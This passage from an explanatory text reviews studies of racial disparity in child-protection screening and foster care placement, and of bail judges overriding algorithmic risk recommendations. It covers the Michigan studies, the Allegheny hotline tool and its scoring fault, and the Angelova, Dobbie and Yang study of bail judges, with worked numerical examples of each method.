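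The researchers used a version of Kitagawa's method to divide the 1.1 points between the two decisions. A screener's decision leads to foster care only if an investigator later places the child, and investigators placed 3.0% of the white children and 4.2% of the Black children they saw. Multiplying the screeners' 5.0-point gap by these rates gives about 0.15 and 0.21 points, or roughly 14% and 19% of the total. In the full calculation, which treats endangered and safe children separately, screeners account for between 13% and 19% of the total and investigators for the rest, although investigators had more time and information.

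Most of the disparity was among children with potential for maltreatment. The system placed 8.5% of the Black children in this group in foster care and 4.5% of the white children. Among children without this potential, the difference was about half a percentage point. Earlier research in Michigan found that foster care helped children in borderline cases, so Baron and colleagues suggest that the agency may be leaving too many white children in dangerous homes. They estimate that cutting Black children's placement rate to the white level would widen the racial gap in adult convictions by 10%. But they acknowledge that a full assessment would include other factors, such as parents' wish to keep their children.

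The gap also depended on the investigator's race. White investigators, who are the majority in Michigan, placed endangered Black children 8.4 points more often than endangered white children, while Black investigators placed them 5.7 points less often. This pattern is hard to explain by facts missing from the researchers' data unless offices gave Black and white investigators different kinds of cases, and the researchers found no sign of that.

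The results hold up without the lenient decision-makers. Using the limits alone, the screeners' disparity is between about 4.95 and 5.1 points, and the investigators' is between 1.2 and 2.1. The biggest worry is that investigators can refer families to services, which might make a home safer. The researchers found that, however effective the services were, the investigators' disparity could be zero only if around 60% of the referred families used them. In one common programme, 5% to 10% did.

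National data don't identify individual investigators, so Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024), in *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement*, had to estimate limits on the disparity rather than its exact size. They found a disparity five times as large among children with potential for maltreatment as among those without. The disparity narrowed between 2008 and 2020, mainly because agencies placed fewer endangered Black children in foster care. Errors in recording race complicate all such estimates. According to *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, another study of child protection, investigators misclassify the race of 8–9% of Black and white children.

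### The Allegheny bounds

Rittenhouse and colleagues could not use lenient screeners in Allegheny, because the county doesn't seem to assign calls at random, so they calculated limits instead. They treated a child as endangered if the child would enter foster care within six months if left at home. *AFST Disparities*, an earlier draft of the study, sets out the steps. Reports that led to no placement count as safe. Reports that staff screened out, or investigated without an immediate removal, count as endangered if someone reported the family again and a child entered foster care within the six months. Only for reports that led straight to a removal is it unknown whether the child would have been endangered at home. The researchers tried ten values of m_g for each race, from none of these children being endangered to all of them, and calculated the disparity for all 100 combinations.

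The published paper gives the results in two different units. In the introduction, the disparity before the tool is 8.8 to 10.5 percentage points. In a later passage, staff were "8.8%–10.4% more likely" to screen in reports involving Black children before the tool arrived, and 6.2%–7.2% more likely afterward.

These figures must be percentage points, because the formulas subtract one rate from another and the chart of disparities by risk band has a scale from 0.02 to 0.1, which is 2 to 10 points. If the 8.8% were a relative difference, it would equal only 3.5 points, since the white screen-in rate is about 40%. The mismatch between 10.4 and 10.5 is probably due to rounding.

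| Reports compared | Gap before the tool | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 10.9 points | 7.6 points |
| Same potential for foster care | 8.8 to 10.4 | 6.2 to 7.2 |
| Similar reports with the same score | 6.4 | 3.3 |

The ranges in the middle row don't overlap, so the disparity fell by at least 1.6 points whatever would have happened to the removed children, though the ranges leave out sampling error. The fall was largest among reports with scores of 18 to 20, where the disparity had also been largest. This is the closest the Allegheny research comes to measuring unwarranted disparity inside a single label.

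Between about 80% and 95% of the raw gap remains after adjusting for potential, both before and after the tool, but that doesn't mean prejudice caused that share of the gap. Few reported children enter foster care within months, so knowing which ones would do so changes the comparison only slightly, as in the example of one rule for everyone. The bottom row comes closer to testing whether staff treated similar families alike, and it still shows a gap of 3.3 points after the tool. But both omitted and included variables could distort that estimate.

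### When the outcome is itself a decision

The earlier objection to training a model on removals also applies to these studies, because none of them measures maltreatment or misconduct directly. In Michigan, a second investigation happens only if somebody reports the family and a screener accepts the report. Removals in Allegheny and arrests in New York also depend on officials' decisions. If these decisions are biased, the method counts part of the bias as real risk.

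Suppose, for example, that 10 of 100 Black children and 10 of 100 white children are in real danger. Staff investigate 90% of the endangered Black children and 80% of the endangered white children. Among safe children, they investigate 50% of the Black children and 40% of the white children, so the true disparity is 10 points. If teachers and neighbours wrongly report five of the safe Black children again, and the researcher counts those five as endangered, the measured rate for endangered Black children falls to 77%, below the white rate of 80%. The gap among children counted as safe is still 10 points, and the estimated overall disparity drops to 8.3 points.

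Baron and colleagues argue that over-reporting of Black children would make their estimates too small. They found similar disparities in calls from professionals, such as teachers and police, and in calls from relatives and neighbours. The results also changed little when they used substantiated maltreatment or later foster care as the outcome. These checks would not detect a bias that all the sources share.

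The method could also overstate unwarranted disparity. Screeners may respond to harm that doesn't lead to another report or a removal within six months, such as chronic neglect. If such harm is more common among the Black children in the data, the method would count some justified disparity as unwarranted. Baron and colleagues found similar results with periods of two to five months, but those shorter periods would also miss longer-term harm.

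Arnold and colleagues accept that misconduct may reflect discrimination in policing, housing or work. They hold those conditions fixed to isolate the part of the disparity that judges could change. Even if they had found no disparity, Black defendants could still have faced discrimination before they reached court.

Rittenhouse and colleagues assume that courts remove only children who are maltreated, and they acknowledge that this may not always be true. They argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often courts make such mistakes, so comparing the years before and after its introduction is still informative. This argument is stronger for the fall in the disparity than for its size. It would fail if investigators or judges had changed their standards for one group at about the same time, but there was little sign of that in the earlier comparison with CPS reports.

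## Do overrides add information or bias?

Allegheny's staff ended with a smaller racial gap than the labels alone would have produced, and Kentucky's judges ended with a larger one. We can't tell from either result whether the people who overrode the labels had good reasons. Suppose a hotline receives 100 reports about group A and 100 about group B, and a tool flags 60 of A's families and 40 of B's for investigation. In both groups, 30% of the flagged families and 10% of the others have homes that are dangerous for a child, which makes 40 dangerous homes in all. In each group, staff then reverse the tool's recommendation for a quarter of the flagged families and a quarter of the others. They might choose these families at random, or they might rely on something the callers said that perfectly distinguishes the dangerous homes from the safe ones.

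| | Investigated, A | Investigated, B | Gap | Dangerous homes investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff follow every recommendation | 60 | 40 | 20 points | 30 of 40 |
| Staff reverse a quarter at random | 55 | 45 | 10 points | 25 of 40 |
| Staff reverse a quarter using what callers said | 55 | 45 | 10 points | 40 of 40 |

Both sets of overrides halve the gap and leave the number of investigations at 100, but the random ones miss 15 dangerous homes and the informed ones miss none. Random overrides narrow the gap because they remove more flags from group A, which has more of them, and add more to group B, which has more unflagged families. Researchers have to look at what happened afterwards to tell informed overrides from random ones.

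### Comparing each judge with the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, who decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge receives a report with a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest, another for the risk of missing court, and a recommendation. Defendants with a new-arrest score of 6, about 16% of the total, get a recommendation to detain. The judges released 54% of these defendants. They also detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended for release, often by setting bail that the defendant did not pay.

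A judge can override the algorithm for two reasons. The judge may want to release more or fewer people in general, or may disagree about which defendants are risky. Angelova and colleagues wanted to measure the second, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

effect of judge j's overrides = M_j − M_alg(R_j).

R_j is the share of defendants that judge j releases, and M_j is the share of those released who then miss court or are arrested again. M_alg(R_j) is what the misconduct rate would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. For example, if a judge releases 80 out of 100 defendants and 12 of them miss court or are arrested again, M_j is 15%. If the 80 lowest-scoring defendants would have produced 10 such cases, M_alg is 12.5%, and the judge's overrides have raised misconduct by 2.5 percentage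 points. For a strict judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, the difference would be zero.

M_j comes directly from the court records. M_alg depends on missing outcomes, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained. Angelova and colleagues estimated it by extending a trend across judges, as Arnold and colleagues did for New York, but separately for each score cut-off. Judges on the same shifts received similar defendants, and some judges released nearly everyone whom the algorithm recommended for release. Extending the trend to a judge who released all of these defendants, who make up 84.5% of the total, gives a misconduct rate of 13.8%. This is the benchmark for a judge who releases 84.5% of defendants. The benchmark for a judge who releases everyone is 14.7%.

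The answer depends heavily on this step. If the researchers had relied on the best and worst possible behaviour for every detained defendant, they could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. On average, overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 reports the same 90% figure. In the 2023 version, the result held under most changes to the method. When the researchers replaced the city's simple points system with a machine-learning model trained on the same facts, the share of judges who did worse rose to 95%.

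They also report that 69% of judges did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random. This figure is less secure, with a standard error of 14 points. It falls to 41% if the analysis ignores differences between shifts, and to 20% if misconduct means only missing court. The published averages show why. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released misbehaved. If 14.7% of all defendants would have misbehaved had everyone gone free, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have. An error of one point in the 14.7% would change that 9% by about six points. The evidence that most judges detained the wrong people is therefore much weaker than the evidence that the algorithm would have chosen better.

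Angelova and colleagues also point out that the city could release every defendant and have a lower misconduct rate than it had with its judges. That rate is a share of the people released, so it could fall even though the number who misbehave would rise from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants.

### Which judges improve on the algorithm

The other 10% of judges made better choices than the algorithm. To find out what distinguished the better judges, Angelova and colleagues had to classify judges individually, using noisy estimates for each one. They called a judge "high-skill" if the probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This definition is generous, so the group probably includes some judges who did slightly worse. At the same release rate, misconduct was still 1.5 points lower under the high-skill judges than under the algorithm, and 3.5 points higher under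 the rest. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half, so the difference isn't only luck.

Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. Experience, sex, race, party and legal training did not predict which judges were in the high-skill group. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in it, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for the judges' other characteristics.

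Low-skill and high-skill judges differed in how they used facts that the algorithm left out. Low-skill judges were 9 percentage points less likely to release defendants with an out-of-state address than similar defendants without one, while high-skill judges were 3 points less likely. Such an address did not predict misconduct well. Low-skill judges also required money bail about 10 points more often than high-skill judges, who more often required supervision or addiction treatment.

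Low-skill judges also reacted to other people's crimes. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by about 6 percentage points over the next four shifts. High-skill judges' release rates did not change after such cases, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.064). Low-skill judges' release rates then returned to normal, as we would expect if the case had alarmed them without giving them any information about the next defendant.

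A judge may also follow or ignore a recommendation for reasons that have little to do with the defendant. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a competitive partisan election, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They returned to their usual behavior shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. This fits Albright's view that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge.

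### Race and the judges' overrides

In this city, overrides widened the racial gap more often than they narrowed it. Angelova and colleagues used Arnold and colleagues' method to compare white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. About two-thirds of the judges released the two groups more unequally than the algorithm would have at the same release rate, and about a third more equally.

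Accuracy and equal treatment tended to go together among the judges. A judge whose racial disparity was one point larger was about 16 points less likely to be in the high-skill group. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, high-skill judges gave less weight to race and more to mental health, addiction and money. They still released white defendants more often than non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, but the difference was smaller than under the algorithm.

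After a case of violent crime by someone else, judges were 10 percentage points less likely to release a non-white defendant, but only 0.7 points less likely to release a white one. The misconduct rate among those released hardly changed, although the estimate is imprecise. During those few shifts, the judges' overrides widened the racial gap without any visible gain in safety.

For white defendants, 92% of judges were less accurate than the algorithm, compared with 80% for non-white defendants. Each share has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the judges' overrides reduced accuracy somewhat less for non-white defendants, even though they usually widened the racial gap.

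### Wrong scores at the Allegheny hotline

The bail test needs random assignment and a single aim that researchers can measure. Bail judges in that city may legally consider only the risk of misconduct. Allegheny's screeners have a broader task, and the county does not seem to assign calls at random. The technical fault that put wrong scores on their screens offers another way to test their overrides.

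De-Arteaga, Fogliato and colleagues first studied the fault in a 2020 paper. When the tool ran, database queries sometimes returned zero for facts that were on file, so a family with a long record might appear to have none. The county later recalculated the scores from the correct data, so the researchers had both the score the screener saw and the score the screener should have seen for each report between August 2016 and December 2017. The two were usually close, and when they differed, the displayed score was more often too low. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could open the family's correct records.

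Reports with the same displayed score had different chances of being investigated, so screeners were not simply following the display.

| Reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | Investigated | Accepted for services, if investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed score too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| All others | About 30% | 15% |

The last column shows whether the screeners were right. "Accepted for services" means that the agency opened a case after the investigation, and investigators do not see the score. The reports that screeners chose to investigate despite a low score were much more likely to lead to a case. Among the reports that should have had the mandatory flag, staff investigated about the same share regardless of the score shown, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

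Staff also resisted some scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the reports that displayed a mandatory flag, but 57% of those whose flag was a mistake. In the 2022 paper, Fogliato and colleagues compared wrongly flagged reports with unflagged reports of similar true risk. Staff seemed more likely to investigate the wrongly flagged ones, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Staff may therefore have resisted wrong flags more than correct ones but still given the wrong ones too much weight. Only 41 reports had a wrong flag, so the researchers treat this as a hint.

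The fault was not random, which limits what the study can show. Models that the researchers trained on the case records could partly predict which scores were wrong. A query that wrongly returns zero can only lower the count for a family that has something on file, so families whose scores were too low probably had more history than others with the same displayed score. Screeners might have investigated them without any score. The study shows that screeners did not follow the scores blindly, and that when they investigated families despite low scores, the agency usually thought those families needed help. It cannot show how often screeners were wrong to dismiss a high score, because nobody investigated those families.

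### The gap during the fault

The better-informed decisions did not change the racial gap. In the 2022 paper, staff investigated 68% of reports involving a Black child and 59% of other reports before the tool arrived, and the gap was still 9 points afterward. The data cover January 2015 to December 2017, a shorter period than the one in which Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap fell. The tool did change which reports staff investigated. The share investigated rose from 65% to 77% among reports that had or would have had a mandatory flag, and fell from 61% to 49% among the others. The share of investigations that led to services or to the reopening of an old case rose from 25% to 33%.

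Staff decisions were also less unequal than the tool's ranking would have been at the same number of investigations. Fogliato and colleagues tested whether this was because staff followed the score more closely for one group. They found no significant difference, although their estimate for the mandatory flag is too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. At any given score, the odds of investigation were about 50% higher for reports involving a Black child, both before and after the tool arrived. The researchers conclude that staff narrowed the gap by weighing things other than the score. Staff can do this and still treat reports with the same score unequally, as the earlier split of the gap between labels and discretion showed.

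Part of that inequality may come from the fault. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that scores displayed for reports about white children were more likely to be too high. If a Black family and a white family both appeared as a 12, the white family was more likely to have a true score below 12, so staff who judged the two correctly would have investigated the Black family more often. They also accounted for the allegations, the caller, and the number and ages of the people involved, and they attribute the racial gap at a given score to these factors and the fault. Their explanation could be right, but unequal reporting may also affect the decision through details such as family size.

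### Experienced screeners

Cheng and Chouldechova mainly asked whether experience changes how people use the tool. They examined about 28,700 reports from December 2016 to December 2019, handled by 76 screeners. Eleven screeners were senior, meaning each had worked on at least 300 reports before the tool arrived and at least 300 after. These eleven handled 41% of the reports.

Senior screeners sent more families for investigation than their colleagues did at almost every score, and their decisions followed the score less closely. Average scores were similar across groups, at 13.3 for senior screeners and 13.0 for both junior and temporary screeners. But supervisors said they sometimes give more complex cases to experienced staff, and a score may not capture that complexity. The relationship between experience and decisions did not differ detectably between reports about Black and white children.

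Cheng and Chouldechova found no sign that experience made screeners better at spotting a wrong score, which suggests that access to the records and the caller's account mattered more. We might expect experience to help, because senior screeners had learned to read the county's records before there was a score. Fogliato and colleagues wondered whether people hired after the tool arrived would be able to spot its errors at all. Senior screeners departed from the score more often, but Cheng and Chouldechova had no reliable measure of maltreatment, so they could not say whether those departures were right.

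### What the staff were trying to do

Cheng and colleagues visited the hotline in July 2021 to ask staff the reasons for their decisions. They watched nine call screeners and four supervisors think aloud as they worked, in sessions of about three hours, and then interviewed them. As described earlier, staff weighed the current allegation and discounted long histories with public agencies. The supervisor also reviewed the caseworker's report and corrected it if necessary before making the decision, so an override at this hotline usually involves at least two people.

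The first version of the tool predicted events over the next two years, while screeners must also judge whether a child is safe now. Suppose a family scores 19 because of an old addiction record, and the caller complains only that a child came to school in dirty clothes. Staff might screen the report out, and a court might remove the child 18 months later after a new crisis. A researcher who judged the decision by the outcome the tool predicts would count it as a mistake, but the staff may have been right about the danger at the time. Angelova and colleagues' test would be hard to apply here even if calls were assigned at random, because it requires an agreed outcome.

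The interviews explain how staff could have narrowed the gap, but they are weak evidence that staff meant to. They took place three years after the period the statistics cover, when the hotline was using a different version of the model. The researchers also showed staff charts of the racial gaps before asking how they made sure their decisions were fair, which may have encouraged them to talk about correcting the tool.

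Staff don't appear to have been deliberately trying to close the gap. Cheng and colleagues point out that staff with that aim would have had little reason to investigate Black children the tool would have screened out, or to screen out white children it would have screened in. Staff often did both. They may have been judging each family on what they knew, with a narrower gap as a side effect, though random overrides would also have narrowed it.

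According to Cheng and colleagues, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's 2019 evaluation for the county found that the tool had reduced the racial gap in screen-in rates but possibly widened the gap in accuracy. If so, staff may have investigated Black and white children at more similar rates but become relatively worse at choosing the right children in one group.
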